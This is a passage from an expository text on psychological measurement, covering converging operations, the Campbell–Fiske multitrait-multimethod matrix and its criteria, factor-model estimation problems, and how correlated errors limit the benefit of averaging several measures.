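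The book also argues against counting every measurement equally. It borrows the remark that anyone would believe dog tracks in the mud over a hundred witnesses who swore that no dog had passed. Ideally, researchers should give less weight to measurements with more known irrelevant variation, and to those that share a source of bias with others. For example, if the hundred witnesses are all friends of the dog's owner, they share a source of bias, so hearing all of them adds little to hearing one.

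### Converging operations

Campbell and Fiske credit the psychologists Wendell Garner, Harold Hake and Charles Eriksen, who had described this way of reasoning as "converging operations" in a 1956 article, "Operationism and the Concept of Perception". People who study perception constantly have to measure indirectly, because they want to know what someone sees or hears but can record only what the person does.

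Suppose an experimenter flashes words on a screen, and people need a longer flash to name a rude word than an ordinary one. They may find rude words harder to see, or they may see them just as well but hesitate to say them aloud. Repeating the experiment will not show which explanation is right, but the experimenter can change the response, for example by asking people to say "table" whenever they see a certain rude word. If the difference disappears, people were probably reluctant to say the rude words.

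Garner had already found a case in which the method produced most of the result. In his 1954 study, listeners judged when one sound was, say, half as loud as another. As Campbell and Fiske explain, their judgments could have depended on the interval they were dividing or on the comparison sounds used in the task. Garner used further operations and found that the comparison sounds were responsible. A researcher with only the first set of judgments could easily have mistaken them for a measurement of how loudness grows.

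Infants are an even harder case because they cannot describe what they see. Proffitt and Bertenthal (1990), in *Converging operations revisited*, describe the aim of converging operations as limiting the alternative explanations for a behaviour. Researchers do not have to start from every conceivable explanation, since they already know a good deal about how adults perceive things and how perception develops. This aim is more modest than "confirming" the first measurement with a second, and probably describes what the second does more accurately, because two measurements can eliminate many explanations and still leave several.

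### What a quantity means if no operation defines it

If operations do not give a quantity its meaning, something else must. Campbell and Fiske start from a distinction the psychologist Benton Underwood drew in 1957 between a researcher's "literary" conception of a trait, which might come from ordinary life or from novels, and the test that serves as its operational definition. Underwood warned that the test might measure something quite different from the conception. Campbell and Fiske complain that he did not explain how to find this out.

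They ask the researcher to start with a conception of a trait, turn it into at least two measurements that are as different from each other as possible, and say which other traits it should differ from. Once she has the results, she can revise her conception, because what the independent measurements "hold distinctively in common" represents it better than her original description did.

Two measures from *Unobtrusive Measures* show why the word "distinctively" is there. The book suggests measuring children's fear as they listen to ghost stories by how much the circle they sit in shrinks. It also mentions widening pupils, which Charles Darwin noted as a sign of fear in 1872. Suppose a researcher uses both measures and they agree, so that the circles that shrink most contain the children with the widest pupils.

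The children may be interested rather than frightened. The book reports that Chinese jade dealers watched their customers' pupils to see which stones they liked, and children may move closer to hear an exciting story better. Nightfall could produce both results without any story, since the children would huddle against the cold and their pupils would widen in the dark. The researcher could have the same person tell an exciting adventure story in the same light. If the circle shrinks and the pupils widen just as much, the two measurements share something that is not specific to fear.

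She can then look for a measurement that separates fear from excitement, such as whether the children want the storyteller to stop. Or she can decide that what she called fear was a more general kind of excitement, and change her conception. Either way, she chose her first measurements using what everyone knows about fear, for instance that danger causes it and that frightened children cling to their parents, even though this was far from a finished definition.

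We can use a conception of a quantity to choose measurements and then use those measurements to correct the conception, although this may look circular. Temperature developed in much the same way. People first judged thermometers partly by whether they rose in things that felt hotter, and feeling was accurate enough for that purpose. Later they trusted thermometers enough to say that a metal handle and a wooden one in the same room have the same temperature, even though the metal feels colder.

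Campbell and Fiske wrote that psychology at its current stage needed to find some agreement between methods, not complete agreement. They thought that once psychologists measured and understood traits better, it might become appropriate to follow Bridgman and distinguish a trait as measured by one method from the same trait as measured by another. But they thought psychologists would more likely explain the effects of each method by further traits, such as the tendency to agree with questions. Bridgman started with a separate concept for each method, whereas Campbell and Fiske would divide a concept when the evidence justified it, as happened in relativity with the length of a moving streetcar.

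### Whether two operations aim at one quantity

Campbell still has to meet Bridgman's demand that anyone who says two operations measure the same thing must show it. He can accept this demand because, in the 1966 book, the claim that several measurements share a relevant component is a hypothesis that the results can count against.

It is less clear what would count as evidence that two operations measure the same quantity. A single match shows very little. A thermometer and a tape measure may both read 37, but if a fever pushes the thermometer up to 39, the tape measure still reads 37. Readings that rise and fall together across many cases are stronger evidence. But schoolchildren's shoe sizes and vocabularies also rise together, because both increase with age, and shoe size does not measure vocabulary.

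Hempel compared scientific concepts to knots in a net, with laws as the threads between them. On this view, agreement between operations is not enough, and researchers must also explain why each operation responds to the quantity. Physicists can do this for electric current, because they have a theory of why the same current turns a coil and deposits silver. For the popularity of the chicks, there is little more than the common-sense idea that people walk towards what they like and say so when asked. The evidence that the two museum measurements share a quantity is of the same kind as the evidence for current, but much weaker.

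Disagreement between two methods can also be informative. Campbell and Fiske suggest considering whether neither method measures the trait, whether only one does, and whether the trait is a single thing. A strict operationalist would not need to explain the disagreement. Green points out that if no property lies behind two operations, nobody should feel uneasy when they give utterly different results. Researchers do feel uneasy, which suggests that few of them hold the strict view when they look at their own data.

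They also tend not to report such results. *Unobtrusive Measures* reports that attempts to confirm a finding by several methods often produce inconsistent results, which are awkward to write up and hard to publish. If so, the published record will make different methods seem to agree more often than they do.

### Whether Campbell was still an operationalist

Campbell and Fiske called their requirements an extension of operationalism, and psychologists were still arguing over the label in 2001. In "On the Failure of Operationism", the psychologist Randolph Grace argued that psychologists in the 1930s had wrongly thought one operation was enough to define a concept. He argued that Bridgman had not made this mistake, since his own examples involved several operations, and that psychologists corrected it when they adopted converging operations in the 1950s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy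 notes that Uljana Feest's account of operational definitions as provisional tools supports this history.

Green replied that the number of operations was not the main problem, because his objection to a single defining operation applies equally to several. If the concept is nothing apart from the operations, "there is nothing" for them to converge on except one another, and if it is something apart from them, operationalism is false as a theory of meaning. Green said he nevertheless fully agreed that experimenters should take several different measures of what they study.

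Bickhard, in *The Tragedy of Operationalism*, argued that defining a concept by a hundred sets of operations is no better than defining it by one. He accused Grace of confusing what a term means with how people measure things and how they test theories. Suppose a psychologist thinks that one of two tasks requires an extra mental step. She predicts that people will take longer and make more mistakes on that task, and she measures both. Her measurements test the prediction, but "an extra mental step" does not mean a certain delay, a certain number of errors, or the two together.

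Bickhard also rejected Grace's claim that converging operations are "the only means" of drawing potentially valid conclusions about things nobody can observe. His example was quarks, the particles that make up protons and neutrons. No one has found a quark on its own, yet physicists accept that quarks exist because the theory has passed many tests. The theory even predicts that no one will find a quark alone, because pulling one free takes enough energy to create new quarks that pair up with it.

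Green and Bickhard seem to be right about meaning. Bickhard is also right that a good theory can support conclusions that no list of measurements would support without it. But his case for quarks draws on particle scattering, particle decay and the jets produced in collisions, which presumably have different weaknesses as evidence. Campbell could welcome this evidence as triangulation and would only have to add that physicists are testing whether quarks exist, which is a different task from estimating a quantity. The 1966 book does not clearly separate the two tasks either, since it describes both a "proposition" that survives a series of imperfect measures and readings that estimate a quantity.

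Bickhard says that Campbell rejected the idea that any number of operations could make up a concept's meaning. He adds that Campbell told him privately how pleased he was with an earlier article in which Bickhard attacked operationalism. This is second-hand testimony from one side of the dispute, but the 1966 book supports it, stating that the operation "is not the ultimate basis for defining the variable". "Multiple operationalism" is therefore a slightly misleading name for a view about evidence.

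### Whether several operations are just a longer definition

An operationalist could still adopt Campbell's practice and call it a definition. She might define an exhibit's popularity as the average of its scores for tile wear, number of visitors and visitor ratings. She would collect the same data as Campbell, and for a while nobody could tell their positions apart.

Then the museum lays a carpet over the tiles. If the exhibit used to score 60 on all three measures, its tile wear score drops to 0 and its average to 40. By the operationalist's definition, the exhibit has lost a third of its popularity. Campbell would say that one measurement has stopped working and the other two show no change. He could replace the tiles with a camera that records how long people stay and regard this as a better measurement of the same thing, whereas the operationalist would then be measuring something new.

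She could rewrite the definition to leave out tile wear whenever there is a carpet. But she would have to add another exception for every mishap that might spoil a measurement, and she could not list them all in advance. When a new one occurred, she would presumably amend the definition because it gave the wrong answer about how popular the exhibit was.

The difference also matters when nothing has gone wrong. *Unobtrusive Measures* warns that when a combined index is related to something else, often only one of its components is responsible. Suppose the museum's popularity index predicts gift shop sales. This may be only because exhibits with many visitors bring more people past the shop, while tile wear and visitors' ratings are unrelated to sales. A director who takes the index as the definition of popularity could conclude that popularity increases sales, and spend money on raising the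 ratings.

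## Testing several traits by several methods: the multitrait-multimethod matrix

A researcher who follows Campbell's advice to measure a quantity in several ways needs a rule for judging the resulting sets of scores. Campbell and Fiske proposed one in 1959. The researcher measures several traits in the same people, using several methods for each trait, and puts all the correlations between the measures into one table, the multitrait-multimethod matrix. A trait is any quantity on which individuals differ, such as honesty. A method is a way of measuring that could be used for many traits, such as an interview or ratings by classmates.

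The table provides two kinds of evidence. Convergent validity is agreement between different methods of measuring the same trait. Discriminant validity is evidence that a measure does not agree too closely with measures of other traits. Someone who proposes a new trait implies that it differs from known traits, so a test of social skill that correlates almost perfectly with a vocabulary test has failed, however reliable it is.

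Correlations can also be high because of method variance, which is differences in scores that come from the way of measuring and not from the trait. In 1920 the psychologist Edward Thorndike noticed that ratings of teachers' intelligence and of their voice quality correlated at 0.63. He found this unreasonably high and blamed a "halo", a general impression that affects every rating. He was probably right, but he had only common sense to judge how high the correlation should have been.

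Method variance also occurs without human raters. In 1937 Anderson measured rats' hunger and thirst with an activity wheel and with an obstruction box, where an obstacle separates the rat from a reward. On the wheel, hunger and thirst correlated at 0.87, about as highly as each measure correlated with a repeat of itself (0.83 and 0.92). Hunger measured on the wheel correlated at only 0.48 with hunger measured in the box. The wheel may have measured mostly how much each rat tended to run.

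### Why two traits and two methods

Most researchers publish only part of such a table. They report either several traits measured by one method or one trait measured by two methods, and both kinds of partial table can mislead.

In a 1957 study by Burwen and Campbell, interviews with 57 people gave a correlation of 0.64 between attitudes to their fathers and attitudes to their bosses. Much of that correlation probably came from the interview itself rather than from a general attitude to authority. The study also used a checklist of descriptive traits, and attitude to the boss in the interview correlated at −0.10 with attitude to the boss on the checklist. When one attitude was measured by interview and the other by checklist, attitudes to father and boss correlated at only 0.08 and 0.19 in the two pairings. Within the interviews, attitudes to bosses correlated even more highly, at 0.76, with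 attitudes to peers, who have no authority.

Mayo's 1956 data show how measuring only one trait can mislead. He compared peers' ratings of 166 people's intelligence and effort with objective measures of both. Rated intelligence correlated at 0.46 with measured intelligence, which would be a respectable result on its own, but it also correlated at 0.46 with measured effort. The two objective measures correlated at only 0.10, too weakly to explain this, so the peers seem to have partly confused the two traits.

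The smallest useful matrix therefore has two traits and two methods. Campbell and Fiske thought two clearly distinct methods were enough to show convergence. Discrimination is never complete, because a researcher can only show that a trait differs from the other traits she measured. Social poise is probably easy to distinguish from an interest in art, but she should also distinguish it from leadership.

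### The four criteria

Campbell and Fiske explained their criteria with invented numbers for three traits labeled only A, B and C. Trochim, in *The Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, suggests imagining a study of schoolchildren in which A is self-esteem, B is self-disclosure (how readily children talk about themselves) and C is locus of control (how far they think they control what happens to them). Method 1 is a questionnaire and method 2 is a teacher's rating. The original table also has a third method.

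| | A1 | B1 | C1 | A2 | B2 | C2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 (self-esteem, questionnaire) | (0.89) | | | | | |
| B1 (self-disclosure, questionnaire) | 0.51 | (0.89) | | | | |
| C1 (locus of control, questionnaire) | 0.38 | 0.37 | (0.76) | | | |
| A2 (self-esteem, teacher) | **0.57** | 0.22 | 0.09 | (0.93) | | |
| B2 (self-disclosure, teacher) | 0.22 | **0.57** | 0.10 | 0.68 | (0.94) | |
| C2 (locus of control, teacher) | 0.11 | 0.11 | **0.46** | 0.59 | 0.58 | (0.84) |

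The figures in brackets are reliabilities, and those in bold are correlations between two methods of measuring the same trait. Campbell and Fiske judge the table as follows:

1. The bold correlations should differ significantly from zero and be large enough to encourage further work. At 0.57, 0.57 and 0.46, they are. This is the criterion for convergent validity, and the other three concern discriminant validity.
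2. Each bold correlation should exceed the correlations of the same two measures with measures that share neither their trait nor their method. For self-esteem, 0.57 easily exceeds 0.22, 0.11, 0.22 and 0.09, and the other two traits also pass. The requirement may seem too obvious to state, but Campbell and Fiske found that published data often failed it.
3. A measure should correlate more highly with the other method's measure of its own trait than with its own method's measures of other traits. The questionnaire passes narrowly, since 0.57 for self-esteem exceeds 0.51 and 0.38. The teacher's ratings fail, since 0.57 is lower than 0.68 and 0.59. Campbell and Fiske thought such failures were typical.
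4. The traits should be related in the same pattern whichever methods are used. Self-esteem and self-disclosure are the most closely related pair within the questionnaire, within the teacher's ratings and across the two, so the table passes.

That pair's correlation is about twice as large as the others across methods, but only about a third larger within the questionnaire and about a sixth larger within the teacher's ratings. Trochim describes it as about twice as large throughout, but only the order of the correlations is the same everywhere.

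The correlation between self-esteem and self-disclosure is 0.51 when both scores come from the questionnaire, and 0.22 when the teacher rates self-disclosure instead. Campbell and Fiske treat this difference as a sign of method variance. The traits are the same in both cases, so the first correlation is probably higher because its two scores share a method. This comparison requires similar reliabilities, because random error in the teacher's ratings would also lower the correlation. Here the teacher's ratings of self-disclosure are slightly more reliable than the questionnaire's (0.94 against 0.89), so random error cannot explain the drop.

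But a reliable rating can still be a poor measure of the trait. If the questionnaire has no method variance, and whatever else the teachers are rating is unrelated to self-esteem, the expected correlation across methods is 0.51 × 0.57 / 0.89, or about 0.33. The teachers' poor measurement of self-esteem could therefore account for more than half of the drop from 0.51 to 0.22. The rest could be due to method variance, but the full drop overstates its effect.

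### Schoolchildren, social intelligence and clinical psychologists

Campbell and Fiske applied the criteria to about a dozen published sets of data, and most met them poorly. In Kelley and Krey's data on schoolchildren, the pupils' ratings and the word test correlated at no more than 0.16 on any trait. The full matrix makes these results look even worse, because the pupils' ratings of different traits correlated at between 0.63 and 0.78.

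The highest of these correlations, 0.78, was between honesty and school drive. The two ratings had reliabilities of 0.80 and 0.89, so random error alone would limit their correlation to about √(0.80 × 0.89), or 0.84. The pupils therefore rated honesty and school drive almost as if they were one trait. Their ratings of honesty also correlated slightly better with the word test's scores for school drive (0.15) and courtesy (0.14) than with its score for honesty (0.12). These small differences may be chance, but they give no reason to think that either method measured honesty in particular.

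The word test had the same problem. Its scores for honesty and poise correlated at 0.37, close to the maximum of about 0.40 that their low reliabilities allowed. The matrix suggests that the pupils and the word test were both at fault, which was unclear from the reliabilities and same-trait correlations alone.

In 1936 another psychologist, Robert Thorndike, compared a test of social intelligence with a test of "mental alertness". Campbell and Fiske later arranged six of his subtests as a multitrait-multimethod matrix, although he had not designed the study as one. They treated social intelligence and mental alertness as the traits, and memory, comprehension and vocabulary tasks as the three methods. The social subtests asked people to remember names and faces, show a sense of humour and recognise mental states.

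If social intelligence were a separate trait, these three subtests should have agreed with one another better than with the mental alertness subtests. Their correlations with one another were 0.30, 0.23 and 0.31, an average of 0.28. Social and alertness subtests that used different kinds of task, and so supposedly shared neither trait nor method, correlated at 0.33 on average. The humour subtest was more closely related to the alertness test's vocabulary questions (0.40) than to either of the other social subtests. The mental alertness subtests correlated more strongly with one another, at 0.38, 0.58 and 0.48. The results do not support the claim that this test measured social intelligence as a separate trait, though they do not rule out that such a trait exists.

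Campbell and Fiske then found better data in a study of clinical psychology students that Fiske had published with E. Lowell Kelly in 1951. The 124 students in the analysis rated themselves on 22 traits. Three teammates who had lived with each student for six days also rated him, as did the assessment staff. For the second criterion, the last column of the table below shows how many of 42 correlations between different traits exceeded the same-trait correlation between teammates' ratings and self-ratings.

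| Trait | Staff and teammates | Staff and self | Teammates and self | Higher correlations, out of 42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assertive | 0.71 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 1 |
| Talkative | 0.82 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 1 |
| Broad interests | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Unshakable poise | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 10 |
| Cool, aloof | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 36 |
| Self-centred | 0.30 | 0.17 | −0.07 | 36 |

The comparison between teammates' ratings and self-ratings is the fairest, because the staff had seen both before making their own. Even for assertiveness, one of the traits that did best, students' self-ratings correlated slightly more with their teammates' ratings of how talkative they were (0.48) than with ratings of how assertive they were (0.46). Students' ratings of their own self-centredness were almost unrelated to their teammates' ratings of it.

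Thirteen of the 22 traits passed a rough statistical version of the second criterion in all three comparisons. The data also did well on the fourth criterion. When Campbell and Fiske compared the 231 correlations between different traits in the self-ratings with the same 231 in the teammates' ratings, the two lists correlated at 0.84. But none of the 22 traits consistently passed the third criterion. They considered this matrix typical of the best that psychologists could then achieve with personality ratings.

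They had not searched the literature exhaustively, but they had not picked out bad examples either, and the unpublished studies they knew of looked similar. They also warned that poor data might have exaggerated the method variance in many cases. Their survey still gives good reason to distrust any single correlation between two measures of a trait when it appears without the rest of the table.

### When a method becomes a trait

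Someone who doubts that Thorndike's test measured social intelligence can use the same six subtests to ask whether memory, comprehension and vocabulary are separate abilities. These abilities become the traits, and social and abstract content become the methods. Campbell and Fiske rearranged the correlations this way without changing any of them.

| Subtests compared | Correlations | If social intelligence and alertness are the traits | If memory, comprehension and vocabulary are the traits |
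|---|---|---|---|
| Same task, different content | 0.31, 0.48, 0.47 | Different traits, same method | Same trait, different methods |
| Different tasks, both social | 0.30, 0.23, 0.31 | Same trait, different methods | Different traits, same method |
| Different tasks, both abstract | 0.38, 0.58, 0.48 | Same trait, different methods | Different traits, same method |
| Different tasks, different content | 0.29 to 0.40 | Different traits, different methods | Different traits, different methods |

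The correlations of 0.31, 0.48 and 0.47 count against social intelligence as a trait, because they show how much the kind of task matters. After the rearrangement, the same correlations are evidence of convergent validity. Those for comprehension (0.48) and vocabulary (0.47) are higher than every correlation in the bottom row, so they meet the second criterion. The correlation for memory (0.31) does not, because several in that row are at least as high.

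Neither arrangement is the correct one, because the choice depends on the question the investigator wants to answer. An employer who wants to hire people with social skills will regard a good memory for names as a nuisance in the test, while a psychologist studying memory will regard the faces as a nuisance. But investigators cannot get whatever result they want by relabelling the columns. In Thorndike's data, social intelligence fails and comprehension passes whatever the investigator's purpose.

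The correlations in the bottom row stay the same in both arrangements, which is why Campbell and Fiske considered the second criterion the most generally relevant. But these correlations are not always easy to interpret. In another set of data, people answered questions about mechanical and electrical facts in both verbal and pictorial form. Scores that differed in both subject and form still correlated at 0.49 and 0.45. This may reflect real competence, for example from experience in a workshop, or it may reflect skill or diligence in taking tests, since both forms used multiple-choice questions and the same kind of answer sheet. Campbell and Fiske concluded that distinguishing these explanations would require more dissimilar methods and more independent traits.

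### Putting numbers on the criteria

Critics soon complained that the criteria depended on judgment. Schmitt and Stults, in *Methodology Review*, list two further objections: the criteria do not separate method variance from random error, and using them means tacitly assuming that methods are unrelated to one another and affect all traits equally. Campbell and Fiske had considered summary statistics but rejected them as neither necessary nor appropriate at that stage, because they wanted psychologists to improve their tests, not just grade them. Trochim also defends judgment, comparing it to a doctor's reading of an X-ray.

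He proposes a simpler design for researchers who cannot measure every trait by every method. They would check convergence and discrimination and leave the comparison of methods to later studies. This design is more practical, but a researcher who follows it cannot compare 0.51 with 0.22, and may publish a result like the 0.64 from Burwen and Campbell's interviews.

An early way to quantify the table uses only averages and subtraction. Schmitt and Stults illustrate it with a 1980 study by King, Hunter and Schmidt, in which five raters judged people's work on four aspects of performance. The average correlation was 0.29 between different aspects judged by different raters, 0.52 between different aspects judged by the same rater, and 0.42 between the same aspect judged by different raters. The method assigns 29% of the variance to a general difference between people, 0.52 − 0.29 = 23% to the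 rater's halo, and 0.42 − 0.29 = 13% to the separate aspects of performance. The remaining 35% is random error and anything peculiar to one rater's view of one aspect of one person's work. The calculation is easy, but it describes only the table as a whole, so it cannot identify a bad rater or a bad measure.

From 1970 onwards, researchers increasingly used factor models, which explain scores by unseen quantities called factors. In the usual model for these matrices, each score has two factors behind it:

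score = a × trait + b × method + error

The loadings a and b give the strength of each link. A computer program searches for the loadings and the correlations among traits and among methods that best reproduce the observed table. With three traits and three methods, there are 36 observed correlations and 24 unknowns, so the data seem sufficient to estimate the unknowns.

In practice, fitting the model often fails. The search may never settle on an answer, or the answer may include an impossible value, such as a negative variance or a correlation above 1. *Estimation Problems in the Block-Diagonal Model of the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1990) reports such problems in 17 of 18 published matrices.

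### Why the models fail

The averages from King, Hunter and Schmidt's study can show part of the reason. Suppose that all the scores have the same loadings, that any two traits correlate at p, and that any two raters' biases correlate at q. If each score has a variance of 1, the trait contributes a² of it and the rater b². The model then requires that

- same aspect, different raters: a² + qb² = 0.42
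- different aspects, same rater: pa² + b² = 0.52
- different aspects, different raters: pa² + qb² = 0.29

These are three equations with four unknowns, so they have many solutions, including these two:

| | Variance from trait (a²) | Variance from rater (b²) | Correlation between traits (p) | Correlation between raters' biases (q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters' biases unrelated | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.69 | 0 |
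| Traits unrelated | 0.13 | 0.52 | 0 | 0.56 |

Both solutions reproduce the averages exactly. In one, the ratings mostly reflect real performance, and people who are good at one part of the job tend to be good at the others. In the other solution, the ratings mostly reflect the raters' own biases, which they largely share. Campbell and Fiske found the same ambiguity in the questions on mechanical and electrical facts.

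With real data, the loadings differ from one score to the next, and the program can use these differences to choose between such solutions. When the differences are slight or the sample is small, the program has very little basis for choosing. Marsh and Bailey, in *Confirmatory Factor Analyses of Multitrait-Multimethod Data*, tested the model on 255 matrices from a survey of 1,556 American boys, with four dates of testing as the methods. It gave a proper solution for only 24% of these matrices and 22% of another 180 that were simulated, although half of the simulated matrices came from data built to fit its assumptions. Large samples and many traits helped. The model worked on all three of the largest matrices, which had seven traits, four dates and all the boys.

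The model can also mislead when it gives a proper solution. Marsh examined three studies in an earlier article with the same main title, *Confirmatory Factor Analyses of Multitrait-Multimethod Data*, and concluded that some of the supposed method factors in each contained variance from the traits, partly because these factors correlated with outside criteria for the traits. A researcher who subtracted such a factor as bias would discard some of what she wanted to measure.

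Marsh and Bailey preferred a model that has no method factors and instead allows the errors of scores from the same method to correlate. It gave proper solutions for 99% of the real matrices and 96% of the simulated ones. But it assumes that different methods share no bias. With King, Hunter and Schmidt's averages, its estimate of the variance due to the trait would always be 42%, however much bias the raters shared. In Marsh and Bailey's simulations with correlated methods, it overestimated the trait loadings only slightly. Stronger correlations between methods would presumably increase the error.

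### A return to the criteria

After decades of work on these models, Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, propose returning to Campbell and Fiske's criteria and correcting the statistics used to apply them. They ask researchers to measure each combination of trait and method with several questions, preferably three or more. A factor model then uses the agreement among these questions to estimate what the correlations between the combinations would be without random error. The model has no separate trait and method factors to disentangle, so the calculation rarely fails. The researcher then applies the criteria to the corrected correlations and calculates a margin of error for each comparison.

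Marsh and colleagues tried this on a 2007 survey of 18,047 eighth-grade students in Australia, Hong Kong, Slovenia and the United States. The traits were students' confidence in their ability, two kinds of motivation, aspirations and achievement. Five school subjects (mathematics, physics, chemistry, earth science and biology) took the place of methods. The same trait in different subjects correlated at 0.43 on average. This was 0.28 higher than the average for different traits in different subjects, so the data clearly passed the second criterion. But it was only 0.04 higher than the average for different traits in the same subject, and in mathematics there was no difference. The sample was large enough to distinguish 0.04 from zero, but a difference this small hardly matters in practice.

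If subjects are treated as the traits, as in the rearrangement of Thorndike's data, the difference of 0.04 becomes −0.04. Marsh and colleagues point out that the sign must reverse in any such table, because the two arrangements compare the same two sets of correlations in opposite directions. They therefore recommend examining both arrangements unless there is a theoretical reason to treat one dimension of the table as mere method.

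The averages also hide large differences between traits. Achievement in mathematics and biology correlated at 0.71, but students' confidence in the two subjects correlated at only 0.13. Students who did well in one subject usually did well in the other, but they didn't necessarily think they were good at both. Marsh and colleagues argue that the usual factor models, which add up separate effects of trait and method, can miss patterns that hold only for some combinations of the two.

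The proposal removes random error, and it replaces impressions of the table with tests that other researchers can repeat. It does not remove error that different methods share, which affects the corrected correlations as it did the original ones. The example also provides little evidence about convergent validity in Campbell's sense, because confidence in physics and confidence in mathematics are not two measurements of one thing. Every trait except achievement was measured by students' answers to similarly worded questions, and students who tend to agree with any statement would raise many of the correlations. A researcher would still need a different method to find out whether the questions on mathematics measure confidence, such as recording whether students choose harder problems when they could pick easy ones.

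## How several imperfect measurements estimate one quantity

Campbell and Fiske's criteria help a researcher decide whether several measures concern the same trait. To estimate the trait, she also needs to know how good each measure is and how to combine them. She cannot compare the scores with the trait itself, but under some assumptions she can infer how strongly each measure correlates with the trait from how strongly the measures correlate with one another.

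### Three measures and one unseen quantity

Suppose she wants to know how shy some children are. A parent rates each child's shyness, a teacher does the same, and an experimenter times how long the child takes to speak to a stranger. She standardises the scores by subtracting each measure's average and dividing by its standard deviation (the square root of the variance), so that every measure has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The one-factor model, which goes back to the English psychologist Charles Spearman's work on intelligence in 1904, treats each score as

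score = loading × quantity + error

Shyness, the quantity being measured, is also on a scale with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The model assumes that the errors are uncorrelated with shyness and with one another. Each measure's variance of 1 is therefore the sum of its squared loading and its error variance. With a loading of 0.8, shyness accounts for 64% of the variance and error for 36%.

The correlation between two standardised measures is the average product of their scores. If their loadings are a and b, the product for each child is

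(a × shyness + error₁) × (b × shyness + error₂)

When we multiply this out, every term with an error in it averages zero. The average of shyness² is 1, so the correlation is a × b.

The researcher cannot work out the loading of the parents' ratings from those ratings alone. She standardised them, so their variance is 1 for any loading between 0 and 1. If the parents' and teachers' ratings correlate at 0.56, she knows the product of the two loadings but not the loadings themselves. They could be 0.8 and 0.7, 0.7 and 0.8, or 1 and 0.56. She could assume that parents and teachers are equally good judges, which would make both loadings about 0.75, but the correlation fits these loadings no better than the other pairs.

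The third measure settles the matter. Suppose the time taken to speak to the stranger correlates at 0.48 with the parents' ratings and 0.42 with the teachers'. If c is its loading, then

ab = 0.56, ac = 0.48, bc = 0.42

Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third gives

a² = 0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42 = 0.64

The parents' loading is therefore 0.8, which makes the teachers' 0.56/0.8 = 0.7 and the stranger test's 0.48/0.8 = 0.6. These loadings are also the correlations between each measure and shyness, so the researcher has estimated how well three measures track something that nobody has observed. She could do this only because she assumed that shyness is all that connects them. (Correlations can also fit the model when no single quantity lies behind them.)

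### When two measures share an error

Parents and teachers talk to each other. If a teacher mentions at a school meeting that a child seems withdrawn, the parents may start to see the child that way, whether or not the teacher is right. Suppose such conversations raise the correlation between their ratings from 0.56 to 0.70 and leave the other two correlations alone. The same calculation now gives the wrong answers:

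| Measure | True loading | Estimated loading |
|---|---|---|
| Parent's rating | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Teacher's rating | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Time to speak to a stranger | 0.60 | 0.54 |

The two contaminated measures look better than they are, and the clean one looks worse. A researcher who saved money by dropping the measure that seemed weakest would lose the only one free of shared error. This can happen when the errors in the two ratings correlate at only about 0.33.

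She could not detect the shared error from the three correlations unless it were very large. The model has three loadings to explain three correlations, so it reproduces them exactly whether or not its assumptions are true. But if the parents' and teachers' ratings correlated above 0.875, the parents' estimated loading would exceed 1, which is impossible.

A fourth measure can reveal the problem. Suppose an observer records how much time each child spends alone in the playground, and this measure has a loading of 0.5. It then correlates at 0.40 with the parents' ratings, 0.35 with the teachers' and 0.30 with the stranger test. Four measures can be divided into two pairs in three ways. If the model is right, multiplying the two pairs' correlations gives the product of all four loadings whichever division is used, so the three results should be equal.

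| Pairs | Without shared error | With shared error |
|---|---|---|
| Parent and teacher; stranger and playground | 0.56 × 0.30 = 0.168 | 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.210 |
| Parent and stranger; teacher and playground | 0.48 × 0.35 = 0.168 | 0.168 |
| Parent and playground; teacher and stranger | 0.40 × 0.42 = 0.168 | 0.168 |

The mismatch in the last column shows that something besides the one quantity connects the measures, but it doesn't show which pair shares an error. The same six correlations would arise if the parents and teachers made independent errors and the stranger test and the playground record shared an error, with loadings of 0.89, 0.78, 0.54 and 0.45. To choose between these explanations, the researcher has to know how the measurements were made. Parents and teachers discuss the children, while the observer in the playground may never have met the experimenter, so a shared error is more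 plausible for the parents and teachers.

She also needs a large sample. With 100 children, a correlation of 0.30 has a standard error of about 0.09, so the true value could be 0.24, which would remove the mismatch. A fourth measure also doesn't protect against an error that affects all the measures in proportion to their loadings. For example, a child who has just moved from abroad and barely speaks the language may seem shy to the parents' friends, the teacher, the stranger and the observer. If the class contains many such children, the three products could still agree perfectly, and the model's estimate of shyness would include difficulty with the language.

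### How much averaging helps

When several instruments give readings in the same units, the obvious way to combine them is to take the average. Suppose there are n thermometers, the error of each has variance σ², and the errors of any two correlate at ρ. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the separate variances plus a term for every ordered pair. There are n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) ordered pairs that each contribute ρσ². Dividing the sum of the errors by n divides its variance by n², so the error variance of the average is

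[nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] / n² = σ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

If the errors are unrelated, ρ is 0 and the formula reduces to σ²/n, so enough thermometers will make the error as small as anyone likes. With ρ = 0.3, the improvement soon stops:

| Number of measurements | Error variance, ρ = 0 | Error variance, ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00σ² | 1.00σ² |
| 2 | 0.50σ² | 0.65σ² |
| 5 | 0.20σ² | 0.44σ² |
| 10 | 0.10σ² | 0.37σ² |
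| 100 | 0.01σ² | 0.31σ² |

Averaging more measurements cannot bring the variance below 0.3σ². Each error can be treated as the sum of two parts, one common to all the thermometers, with variance 0.3σ², and one specific to each thermometer, with variance 0.7σ². Averaging readings from ten thermometers reduces the variance of the second part to 0.07σ² and leaves the first part unchanged.

Ten measurements of this kind estimate the quantity less accurately than three independent ones, and adding more of them never matches the accuracy of four independent ones. A researcher with a limited budget should therefore usually look for a new kind of measurement before adding another of the same kind, even if the new one is somewhat less accurate.

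### Weights for accuracy and independence

*Unobtrusive Measures* advised researchers to give less weight to measurements with more irrelevant variation and to those that share a bias with others. Both parts of this advice can be made exact. If the errors are independent, weighting each measurement in proportion to 1 divided by its error variance gives the average with the smallest error variance. Suppose one thermometer has an error variance of 1 and another has 4. The best weights are 80% and 20%, and the weighted average has an error variance of 0.8. A plain average has an error variance of 1.25, which is worse than using the more precise thermometer alone.

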